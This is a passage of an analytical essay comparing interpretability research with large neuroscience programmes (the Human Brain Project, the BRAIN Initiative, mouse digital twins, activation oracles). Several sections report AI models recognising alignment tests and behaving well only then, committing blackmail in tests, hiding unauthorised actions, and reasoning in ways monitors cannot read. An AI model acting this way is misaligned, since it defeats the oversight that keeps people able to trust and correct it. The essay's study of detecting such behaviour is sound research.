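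This result partly supports the map-first view, whose supporters have always said that a broad survey finds things nobody thought to ask about. It gives less support to the hope of a complete list. The DeepMind researchers note that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error, and they see no sign that the error will disappear.

### When a model recognises a test

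The team's leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent on the company's usual alignment tests, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a simple form of steering. As Nanda describes it, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. They used this difference as a vector for test recognition and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran. This partly suppressed the recognition, and measured misalignment rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did not beat this vector, despite years of work on them.

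If the vector also contained something related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour behind the higher figure instead of uncovering it. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it applies here. However, Lindsey's team also found vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, so the result depends on the choice of vector. The experiment is good evidence that the 0 percent figure could not be trusted, but much weaker evidence that the true rate is 8 percent.

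The work also did not begin with a proxy task. Lindsey's team steered the model towards treating the situation as real to see what would happen, and noticed more blackmail. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. The example is therefore better evidence for simple methods than for choosing a task at the start.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

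A year later Anthropic's team also changed course. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. This proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science, including research that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

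Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation drove the decision. These questions are specific and have a deadline, and a general catalogue of features may not answer them.

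DeepMind's advice to start with simple methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, is also harder to apply when the model doesn't write its reasoning out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers therefore have a greater need for methods that inspect activations directly. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to support some of its monitoring, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

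The two changes of strategy are not independent evidence, because Lindsey gave feedback on the DeepMind post and the DeepMind team drew its main example from Lindsey's work. Both teams also work for companies that release new models every few months. Their decisions reflect what they think will help soon, and a university group with more time could reasonably choose differently.

### The case against demanding an early pay-off

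Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the DeepMind post, arguing that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths. In his view, researchers who must explain in advance how their work will have an impact, and expect it to pay off within ten years, will avoid curiosity-driven projects and so miss the discoveries that matter most. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theory.

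Ngo also worries that a generation of safety researchers will give up on understanding intelligence at a fundamental level before learning what that would involve. This worry is mainly about other parts of the field, but Ngo sees pragmatic interpretability as a step in the same direction.

Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so their examples don't show how often open-ended research fails. They also had questions, about why bodies move as they do and where species come from, but no deadline for producing a practical application. Ngo's objection is therefore an argument against short deadlines, and a supporter of question-first research could accept all of it. It gives less support to collecting a complete dataset before choosing a question. Another reply in the same discussion was that most progress comes from modest steps.

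The DeepMind team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration, though its members disagree about how much of this to do. It cannot rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would succeed with more time, and wants such work to continue as one approach among several, subject to the same tests on tasks as the others. But it thinks the next researcher to join the field should probably be more pragmatic, because curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies. It finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

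For exploratory projects, it suggests a time limit, ideally two weeks, after which researchers look for a task that can validate what they have found. They may continue if they see signs of progress, but should do so deliberately. The team allows more time for work where results inevitably take longer, such as designing new network architectures. FlyWire's proofreading took years and would have needed the same exception.

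## The view that a predictive model is enough

Jeff Lichtman, who maps brain wiring at Harvard, doubts an assumption shared by both views so far, that someone with the right data or the right question will eventually be able to explain how the system works. In an interview with Nautilus, he answered "No" when asked whether neuroscientists would ever have a holistic understanding of the brain. He compared the brain to New York City, which nobody claims to "get", even with all the data, because too much happens there at once. Language puts one idea after another, so it is poorly suited to describing a million simultaneous events. Lichtman also mentioned the stock market, where making money probably depends on knowing how to use the data rather than on understanding economics.

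In that conversation Lichtman settled for describing the brain, as astronomers describe the sky with the Hubble telescope. The interviewer, a doctoral student with 48 terabytes of rat recordings to interpret, was not satisfied. A description has to leave things out, and choosing what to omit already takes some understanding.

Jain and Lichtman have since proposed a more demanding goal. They would say that researchers understand a neural circuit to the extent that they can do three things:

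1. Simulate its activity under many different inputs, given its wiring and the relevant physiology.
2. Predict what would change if someone silenced particular neurons, cut connections or altered the strength of synapses.
3. Generate artificial connectomes that nobody can tell apart statistically from real ones.

None of this requires an explanation simple enough for a person to grasp. Jain and Lichtman think such explanations are hard to find because brains evolved through an accumulation of accidents, some ingenious and some clumsy, and they cite the roundworm as evidence. The roundworm is ambiguous evidence, though, because its wiring diagram also lacks much of the information a good explanation would need.

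Predicting the effects of interventions is the most convincing of the three benchmarks, because it requires a model to get causes right. Generating realistic connectomes is the least convincing, because a program could imitate the statistics of wiring without modeling what the wiring does. The definition also suits its proposers, who build maps with AI (Jain leads Google's connectomics team), but that is no reason to reject it.

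### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, describe a digital twin that researchers can test in place of the animal. A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. For this one, the team used calcium imaging to record about 66,000 neurons in eight mice while the mice watched a total of more than 900 minutes of natural video. Cameras tracked each mouse's eye, and a sensor measured how fast the mouse ran on its treadmill.

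The network has four modules. The perspective module uses the position of the eye to work out which part of the screen each part of the retina sees. The modulation module turns running speed and pupil size into a summary of how aroused the mouse is. The core, which does most of the work, combines the video with this summary and produces 512 numbers for every location in the visual field, updating them as the video plays. The readout module then predicts the activity of each neuron as

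r = exp(h · w + b)

where h is the core's 512 numbers at the location that the neuron responds to, w is a set of 512 weights specific to that neuron, and b is its baseline. Everything that distinguishes one neuron from another in the model is therefore in its location, its weights and its baseline.

This design makes it quick to add a new mouse. The team froze the core and fitted only the other three modules, using 4 to 76 minutes of the new mouse's responses to video. The team also trained complete networks from scratch on the same recordings for comparison.

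A neuron responds differently each time the mouse sees the same clip, so even a perfect model would not match the recordings exactly. The team allowed for this by scoring each neuron as

CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

where CC_abs is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, averaged over repeats of the clip, and CC_max is an estimate of the highest correlation that the noise allows. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of video was enough for a median score above 0.65 in every new mouse. Networks trained from scratch needed more than an hour. Squaring 0.65 gives about 0.42, so at that score the model accounts for a little under half of the predictable variation in a typical neuron. The shared core also helped with the MICrONS mouse, for which each recording session supplied only about 42 minutes of training data. It raised the median scores from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76.

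The twin had learned only from natural videos, but it also predicted responses to still images, flashing dots, drifting striped patches, moving noise and fields of moving dots. For the striped patches, it reached a median score above 0.55 with 16 minutes of natural video, while networks trained from scratch needed over an hour of video. The researchers also used artificial stimuli to find each neuron's preferred edge or stripe angle, first in living mice and then in their twins. For the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest preferences, the two angles typically differed by 4 degrees. Researchers can therefore run some standard experiments on the twin, even after killing the mouse to map its wiring.

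The readout weights also contained some anatomical information, although the network had never received any. A simple classifier used a neuron's 512 weights to identify which of four visual areas the neuron was in, with 68 percent accuracy against 25 percent by chance. It identified which of 11 cell types the neuron belonged to with 32 percent accuracy, against 9 percent by chance. The weights improved on predictions made from depth. The team checked this because cell types lie at different depths and imaging quality changes with depth, so the classifier could have been detecting depth alone. Other MICrONS researchers have used the same weights to help predict which neurons connect.

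The twin comes close to meeting the first of Jain and Lichtman's benchmarks without a wiring diagram. But silencing a neuron in a real cortex can affect the cells it connects to, and the twin cannot predict those effects. The model computes each recorded neuron's output from the core and feeds none of those outputs back, so setting one to zero would leave the predictions for all the other neurons unchanged.

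### Turning activations into words

Researchers don't need to build a digital twin of a language model, because they can run and alter the model itself. If simulation and intervention were enough for understanding, they would already understand every model they can run. They still lack a way to get readable answers to questions about the model's activations.

An activation oracle is one attempt at this. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started with a copy of the model under study and trained it to answer questions about activations. The oracle receives a prompt containing a placeholder token and a question, such as whether a text is positive in tone. At an early layer, the researchers add the activation they want to know about, v, to the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, h:

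h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different sources have a consistent size when added. Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activation.

The researchers then tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, each model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method, even though it had not been trained on activations from a model with this sort of extra training. For one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that ignores activations and has the model continue a message beginning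 "The secret is".

Oracles are hard to evaluate because they can reach a correct answer in the wrong way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from the text, as any reader could. This is less of a problem for the secret-word test because the word does not appear in the prompt.

An oracle also needs training questions with known answers, and nobody knows in general what an activation encodes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a way round this that uses two copies of the model, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a few short passages of text. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the activation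 from the text alone, giving ĥ. Training minimises |h − ĥ|², the same kind of error that an SAE minimises, but the information has to pass through ordinary language instead of a dictionary of features.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the team first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. The team had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each text. After this stage, the reconstructions captured 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to good reconstructions, then raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

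A description can allow good reconstruction and still be false, because the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something that affects behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activation produced a rhyme about a mouse or a house roughly half the time.

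The method has been most useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the team to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. A researcher with an oracle would have had to think to ask about the user's native language.

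### When the translator invents something

The verbalizer is a language model, and it makes things up. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

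Researchers can catch these errors because they have the text, but they have no record of what a model believed, so a description of an unspoken suspicion is much harder to check. The verbalizer might infer from the context that a model in that position would be suspicious, and report a thought the model never had.

The team tested the descriptions by changing the situation and checking whether the descriptions changed too. Descriptions mentioned a test more often when researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in one, and usually less often when they made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, but the rates themselves mean little. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions showed suspicion of being tested less often than the model's own written reasoning did, apparently because the team sampled only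 50 tokens from each long response.

Sampling is hard to avoid because the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. The team considers it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool and involves no second language model that could invent a story. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it using the matrix

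J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

which measures how a small change in an activation h at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Applying J to an activation, followed by the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. For code containing a bug, for example, the list can show that the model has noticed the bug before it writes anything about it.

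The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results.

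The errors these tools make support Lindsey's judgement that the tools can help with Anthropic's monitoring but are not reliable enough to be its main defence. A false alarm takes up some of an investigator's time, but people who trust the monitor too much could miss a thought that the verbalizer left out or that cannot be put into words well.

### Accurate predictions from a false theory

Serre and Pavlick (2025) argue in *From Prediction to Understanding* that even perfect prediction is no substitute for an explanation of the mechanism. Their example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well by having them move on epicycles, circles attached to other circles, although the planets do not move that way. They also cite networks that learned to predict simulated orbits accurately but failed at related physics tasks, which suggests that the networks had not learned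 Newton's laws. In their view, the mouse model's partial match with anatomy does not reveal how the cortex computes, and neuroscientists risk replacing one black box with another.

A supporter of prediction can reply that epicycles fail Jain and Lichtman's test of interventions. Epicycles predict where Mars will be next year, but not how its orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. A model that correctly predicted the effects of many interventions would have to capture much of the causal structure, whether or not anyone could put it into words. This is a good defence of the definition, but the mouse twin still fails the test because it cannot predict the effect of silencing a neuron.

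Serre and Pavlick would use mechanistic interpretability to find out how such models make their predictions. If that worked, researchers could study the twin, which is easier to experiment on than a mouse. But they would then need to show that the brain uses the same mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same responses.

A twin may also fail outside its training data. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on new kinds of image, but always with a mouse watching a screen with its head held still. They accept that it models only part of the visual system under passive viewing. A mouse chasing a cricket might use the same neurons differently, and the twin would still produce a prediction, with no sign that it was unreliable. Similarly, a twin of the weakly electric fish trained on the early experiments, which distorted the whole electric field, would have had no examples of the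 small distortions that prey cause. Researchers can guard against this by testing a twin's surprising predictions in living animals, but they can't test them in an animal whose brain has already been sliced for mapping.

Supporters of the three views disagree about whether a very large programme needs an agreed question, and what a wiring map adds when researchers already have one. They also disagree about how well wiring predicts activity, and whether studying wiring and activity together reveals new principles. They dispute whether brains and language models have natural parts to list, and whether a function can be assigned to a place. For language models, it is also unclear whether mapping can keep pace with the systems being mapped, and whether full access to a network changes the lessons from neuroscience.

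## Does a very large programme need an agreed question? The Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative

The Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative both began in 2013. The Human Brain Project started with a single goal, to simulate the whole human brain on a computer. The BRAIN Initiative instead funded many competing teams to build tools, and mostly let them choose their own questions.

### The promise of a simulated brain

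Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), had worked on simulating a small piece of rat brain since 2005. His Blue Brain Project, a collaboration with IBM, modelled a cortical column, a group of about 100,000 neurons that some researchers regard as a functional unit. In a 2009 TED talk, Markram proposed to simulate all 86 billion neurons of the human brain, about 860,000 times as many as in the column. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. He also suggested that the simulation would help researchers discover drugs, understand Alzheimer's disease and avoid some animal experiments.

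To help European industry catch up in computing and other technologies, the European Commission set up a competition for "flagship" projects that would each receive about €1 billion over ten years. A jury of 25 experts, whose names the Commission kept secret, chose the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene. At least one juror was a neuroscientist, but the others came from different fields.

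Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was outside the project, doubts that the Human Brain Project would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Christoph Ebell, later the project's executive director, described a feedback loop in which officials asked for more exciting proposals and scientists then promised more.

The grant proposal was more cautious than the talk. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the proposal's aim as building a computing infrastructure for brain research "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The project could build that infrastructure without ever simulating a brain. But Markram kept saying in public that the project would simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, and this was the goal most people knew.

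The budget was also less certain than it looked. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) gives the planned total as €1.19 billion. The Commission intended to pay only about half, and scientists had to raise the rest from national funders and other sources. The project eventually received €607 million. Pipa and colleagues describe all of it as EU funding, but Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, first published in *Nature*, attributes only €406 million to the EU.

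### The revolt of 2014

The Human Brain Project launched in October 2013 and was in trouble within months. Its three-member executive committee, which included Markram, cut cognitive neuroscience from the plan for the second phase, removing 18 laboratories. This part of the project studied how the brain makes decisions and controls emotions. Its leader, Stanislas Dehaene, withdrew at the end of May 2014, citing a lack of confidence in the management.

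On 7 July, 154 neuroscientists sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They objected that the project's approach had been too narrow from the start and was becoming narrower, that partners were leaving, and that its governance was neither open nor flexible. According to Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*, they wanted an open review by publicly named reviewers, some of whom would stay on to check that the project followed their recommendations. Otherwise, they wanted the Commission to spend the money on grants for individual researchers. They said they would not apply for the partnering grants on which half the budget depended until the Commission met their demands.

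Markram replied that the critics were a minority within the project and called the accusations of secrecy "entirely groundless". Karlheinz Meier, a physicist, headed the computing section, which had no complaints but had also not lost a subproject. He suggested that biologists were less used to projects of this size.

By September the letter had more than 750 signatures. That month, *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) set out the scientific case against the project. Frégnac had joined the project himself, and he later wrote the 2017 critique of industrial neuroscience. He and Laurent argued that a large simulation makes sense only if data constrain it and researchers use it to test precise hypotheses. The project had no detailed wiring map to guide the simulation, no common format for data collected under different conditions, and no biological hypothesis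 to test.

The lack of a hypothesis is the most serious of these problems. A model of billions of neurons has an enormous number of unmeasured settings. Researchers could blame almost any of them if the model failed to behave like a brain, and would not know which ones mattered if it succeeded. More data would help, but the team would still need to decide in advance what result would count against the model.

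Defenders of the project compared it to the Human Genome Project, but Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had well-defined goals and mostly technological obstacles. They also rejected a comparison with CERN, the particle physics laboratory, because physicists there share large instruments to test carefully constructed hypotheses. They saw three options for the project: drop the neuroscience and change the name, split the neuroscience and the computing into separate programmes, or restore the experiments with proper funding and oversight.

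Many of the critics had an interest in the outcome, because they ran neuroscience laboratories and feared that the project would divert money from research like theirs. But the project's own mediators soon agreed with most of their criticisms.

### The mediators' findings

The project set up a mediation committee of 27 insiders and outsiders, which reported in March 2015. All but two members sided with the critics on nearly every point. According to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015), the committee found the project's plans for whole-brain simulation and for health "overly ambitious" but fully supported its work on software and data tools.

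The findings on governance were worse. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board that distributed money among 112 institutions, and some of that money went to board members' own projects. Markram also sat on every advisory board he reported to. The people best placed to notice that the simulation was failing therefore had the most to lose by saying so.

The mediators recommended fewer priorities, concrete goals that the project could reach in its lifetime, the return of cognitive neuroscience, and open competitions for outside groups. The board of directors had already voted in February to replace the executive committee with a larger board, and Markram lost his leadership role. Research groups would have to reapply for funding every two years.

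The work also changed. In 2016 the project launched six computing platforms for brain simulation, robotics and other uses, which were largely separate at first. During its last three years the project combined them into EBRAINS, an online service that gives researchers brain atlases, datasets, models, simulation software and access to supercomputers. Simulation continued, but mostly of single regions or of whole brains in much less detail.

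### Success by two different standards

Pipa and four other experts assessed the whole decade for the Commission in 2024 and reached a strongly positive conclusion. They counted more than 3,000 publications, 12 granted patents and 12 start-ups. They gave most weight to EBRAINS, which had about 8,500 users from some 1,500 institutions by September 2023 and has since passed 10,000 users. The project exceeded 9 of the 15 targets it set itself, and did especially well on those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS.

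The experts also praised the project's atlas of the human brain. To make it, researchers stained 20-micrometre-thick slices of donated brains, photographed them and reassembled the images in three dimensions. They then used the arrangement of the cells to draw the borders between regions. Because the atlas combines several brains, each of its more than 200 maps gives the probability that a point belongs to a region. Researchers using the atlas found six regions of the prefrontal cortex that nobody had described before.

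The panel's main medical example was a model for patients with epilepsy that medication does not control. Surgeons can sometimes help these patients by removing the tissue where seizures start, but they have to find it first. Researchers use a patient's brain scans to build a network model of the brain's regions and their connections. They give each region equations that can produce seizure-like activity. They then adjust the model's settings until its activity matches electrode recordings of the patient's seizures, and these settings indicate where the seizures begin.

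The EPINOV clinical trial, with 356 patients, is testing whether this improves surgery. Its results were still pending when the panel finished writing in July 2024. EPINOV is a better test than anything in the original plan for the simulation, because it could show that the model does not help.

The Human Brain Project had not simulated a human brain. Its detailed map of one part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory, contained about 5 million neurons, or one for every 17,000 in the brain. Frégnac, one of the project's critics, called its output "fragmented and mosaic-like". Fred Wolf, a theorist who left after signing the open letter, told *Nature* that he would expect a ten-year project to produce a conceptual breakthrough, and that this one had not. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, said that the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer, because its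 goal was simply to understand the brain.

The panel agreed with some of these criticisms. It found that early work on cognition rarely went beyond the state of the art and that the research on brain-inspired AI was fragmented. It also conceded that the whole-brain models could not yet represent processes such as cognition. The two verdicts differ mainly because the panel judged the project by its infrastructure, publications and users, whereas the critics judged it by whether it had produced the promised simulation and new ideas about how the brain works.

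Each standard has a weakness. The panel's members had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, and they relied largely on its own reports and on interviews with people inside it. They acknowledge that the user figures may be biased because the figures do not distinguish people who logged in only once, and that nobody has an exact count of users from outside the project. Hardly any programme would pass Wolf's test, since nobody can plan when a conceptual breakthrough will happen. It is fairer to criticise the project for not producing the simulation, because Markram had named both the goal and the date.

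Pipa and colleagues also praise the project for its flexibility in redefining its goals. This probably saved the project, since the original plan was unworkable, but a project with that flexibility can nearly always report that it has met its goals.

### Tools before questions in the United States

When President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, many American neuroscientists feared, like their European colleagues, that the goal was vague and would take money from other research. Officials paused the programme and asked 15 brain experts to design it through a year-long series of public workshops.

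The experts' report, *BRAIN 2025*, appeared in 2014. It called for researchers to identify the brain's cell types, map its circuits at every scale, record far more neurons at once and test cause and effect by changing neural activity. It also called for better theory, studies of the human brain, and work that combined all of these to explain how the brain produces thought and behaviour. The first five years would focus on building tools, and the next five on using them to make discoveries. According to Bio-IT World, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sought $4.5 billion over 12 years.

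Ten NIH institutes share the management of the BRAIN Initiative, and other federal agencies run their own parts. Teams compete for grants through peer review, in which other scientists judge each application. Scientific American suggested in 2015 that the initiative was really a way of funding scattered innovation, and that calling it a megaproject was perhaps clever publicity. Peer review is known to favour established ideas, so competition does not guarantee variety.

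Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, complained in *The Trouble With Brain Science* (2014) that neither programme had seriously considered what a good theory of the brain would look like. He argued that researchers lacked a way to connect neurons to the elements of thought, as DNA had connected heredity to chemistry, and that too little of the money went towards finding one. *BRAIN 2025* did ask for theory, but nobody can say in advance what the missing theory would be or which grant would produce it.

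The initiative has produced many of the resources neuroscientists now use, including a census of the mouse brain's cell types and, through the intelligence agency IARPA, the MICrONS dataset. Its supporters also point to possible treatments. In *From Discovery to Hope*, Montojo (2026), who has supported the initiative for more than a decade as a foundation partner, describes a small pilot study of people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Researchers identified patterns of activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, that accompanied anxiety and traumatic memories, then programmed implanted devices to respond to such patterns with electrical stimulation. The study shows how a tool can lead to a question about treatment, but it is too small to measure how well the treatment works.

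### The budget since 2022

The NIH part of the programme depends on money from the ordinary annual budget and from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set its yearly amounts in advance and provides no money after the 2026 budget year. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains the figures up to 2025, and the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) gives the 2026 total.

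| Budget year | Ordinary budget ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

Funding over these five years totalled about $2.45 billion, more than three times what the Human Brain Project received in a decade. In 2023, Cures Act money rose sharply and Congress halved the ordinary budget. When the Cures Act money then fell on schedule, Congress did not reverse its cut, so total funding dropped by about 40 percent in 2024 and another 20 percent in 2025. These drops are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the science.

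The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that in spring 2026, 150 organisations asked for $468 million for the following year to offset the end of the Cures Act money. Researchers also worried that NIH's policy of paying for some grants several years in advance would leave less for new ones. By September, applicants for one grant were complaining that they had about a month to apply, a deadline that a former recipient called "crazy" in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026).

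Spreading its money across many grants protected the BRAIN Initiative from a bad decision by one leader, but not from budget cuts by Congress. Large resources such as the cell atlases need steady funding for years, and NIH now lists their long-term sustainability among its priorities.

### Comparing the two programmes

| | Human Brain Project | BRAIN Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | Markram and a small group, then the mediators and a larger board | A panel of 15 experts, after public workshops |
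| Whether failure could be recognised | Yes for the simulation promised within ten years; much less so after the goals changed | Often for a single tool; hardly at all for the programme as a whole |
| Who held the money | At first a board whose members also received grants | Congress and ten NIH institutes, with peer review |
| What outlived it, or probably will | EBRAINS, the brain atlas, several start-ups | Cell atlases, recording tools, public datasets |
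| What researchers learned about the brain | New regions and finer anatomy, but no general account of cognition | Many more cell types and connections, but still no general theory |

The comparison does little to support the idea that a very large programme needs a single agreed question. The BRAIN Initiative had none and produced tools and data that researchers widely use. The Human Brain Project had a single goal, but many of the neuroscientists it needed had never agreed to it. Its best results came from work on narrower problems, such as finding where a patient's seizures begin.

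John Ngai, the director of the NIH programme, defends collecting data without a hypothesis by arguing that big science is "not always about moonshots", especially when nobody is sure of the steps towards the goal. This argument is reasonable for building tools, because a new probe that records ten times as many neurons is useful to people with different questions, and anyone can check whether it works. It is weaker for the larger aim of understanding the brain, because no result from the BRAIN Initiative could show that the aim had failed.

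It is hard to know how much the choice of goal mattered, because the Human Brain Project had both an unrealistic goal and badly conflicted management, and either could have caused the revolt. The graphene flagship is the closest thing to a control. It had the same funder, the same start date and a similar budget, and it caused little controversy. But its leaders shared power widely and had a clear engineering task, to develop products from a known material, so it differed in both management and goal.

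EBRAINS has not yet shown that it can keep running without special support. The Commission rejected a request for €38 million in March 2023, reopened the call in June and eventually granted the money for work until 2026. The value of EBRAINS is better judged by whether researchers outside the original project will pay for the service, or persuade their governments to, than by the number of registered users.

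### Promises about language models that could fail

A programme to map a frontier model would probably promise a complete list of the model's features, or a reliable way to detect dangerous behaviour. These two promises differ in whether anyone could show them to be false. The programme would not need to promise a simulation, since anyone with the weights can run the model.

Nobody could do so for the complete list at present, because researchers have no independent count of a model's features. A team could always announce a longer list as progress. As with the simulated brain, critics could rightly call the list unfinished even if supporters were also right that it was already useful.

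Promises about detection are easier to test. In April 2025 Dario Amodei set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that can reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The deadline is much closer than Markram's, and a company can check its progress with experiments on existing models. But the goal does not specify which problems count or how often a method may miss one. It was probably still some way off in December 2026, given the team's own doubts about its tools, though nobody could tell how far without a more precise definition.

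A team could make such a goal precise before starting. Suppose outsiders take 20 copies of a model, train a hidden aim into ten of them and leave the other ten without one. The mapping team commits to finding at least eight of the ten aims by a set date, while wrongly flagging no more than one of the clean copies. It also has to do better than colleagues who only question the model and read its written reasoning. If the team misses any of these targets, it has not kept its promise. Anthropic's team now prefers a horizon of 6 to 18 months, so a promise made in December 2026 would be due between June 2027 and June 2028.

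Passing the test would not prove that the method can find aims that arise by accident, which may look different inside the model from aims that researchers put there. The programme would therefore need new tests as researchers found real cases. It should still report its results on the original test, so that changing the goal could not hide a failure.

The mediators' findings about money apply here too. An AI company that maps its own model usually sets the goal, pays the researchers and decides whether the results justify releasing the model. Even honest researchers may find it hard to report that an expensive programme has failed. Outsiders could reduce the problem by choosing the hidden aims and keeping the answers secret until the deadline.

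### An experiment on the dispute itself

Neuroscientists probably can't settle whether a large programme needs an agreed question by comparing existing programmes, because these differ in too many ways. They would need several programmes with similar budgets and management, some of which started with a question and some with a general survey. Independent judges would then have to assess what each had discovered after perhaps ten years, and funders are unlikely to pay for such a comparison.

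Interpretability researchers could run a small version within a year, because copies of a model are identical. Two teams would receive the same model, the same computing budget and six months. One team would start with a list of questions about the model's behaviour, while the other would build the most complete general map it could. At the end, both would have a week to answer those questions and a second list that neither had seen.

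The team with the questions should do better on the first list. The second list matters more, because supporters of mapping say that a general map helps answer questions nobody thought to ask. If the mapping team did no better on that list, supporters would lose their main argument, at least for maps that take six months to build. If it did much better, a company that can't predict what its next model will do wrong would have a good reason to pay for the map.

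## What does a wiring map add when the question comes first? The retina and insect navigation

Nobody has fairly compared research that starts with a question to research that starts with a survey. The next best evidence comes from circuits where researchers already had a precise question when they examined the wiring, such as the circuit in the mouse retina that detects the direction of motion and the one in the fruit fly brain that keeps track of direction during navigation.

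### How a retina could detect direction

The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which excite ganglion cells, whose axons run to the brain. Amacrine cells add sideways connections. Some ganglion cells respond strongly when something moves in one direction, called the preferred direction, and hardly at all when it moves the opposite way, called the null direction. The light-sensitive cells don't respond differently to the two directions, so the difference must arise later in the circuit.

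Physiologists discovered these ganglion cells in the 1960s, and the search for what makes them selective for direction eventually centred on the starburst amacrine cell. This cell has no axon. Its dendrites spread out from the cell body like spokes and release transmitters from their outer parts. Each dendrite responds best to motion from the cell body towards its tip. According to *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs*, destroying starburst cells impairs a reflex that depends on detecting visual motion, and switching them off temporarily makes ganglion cells less selective for direction.

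Starburst cells release both GABA, which inhibits ganglion cells, and acetylcholine, which excites them. That left several explanations open, and they predicted different wiring:

- Starburst cells inhibit a ganglion cell mainly during null motion because they make more synapses on it from one side.
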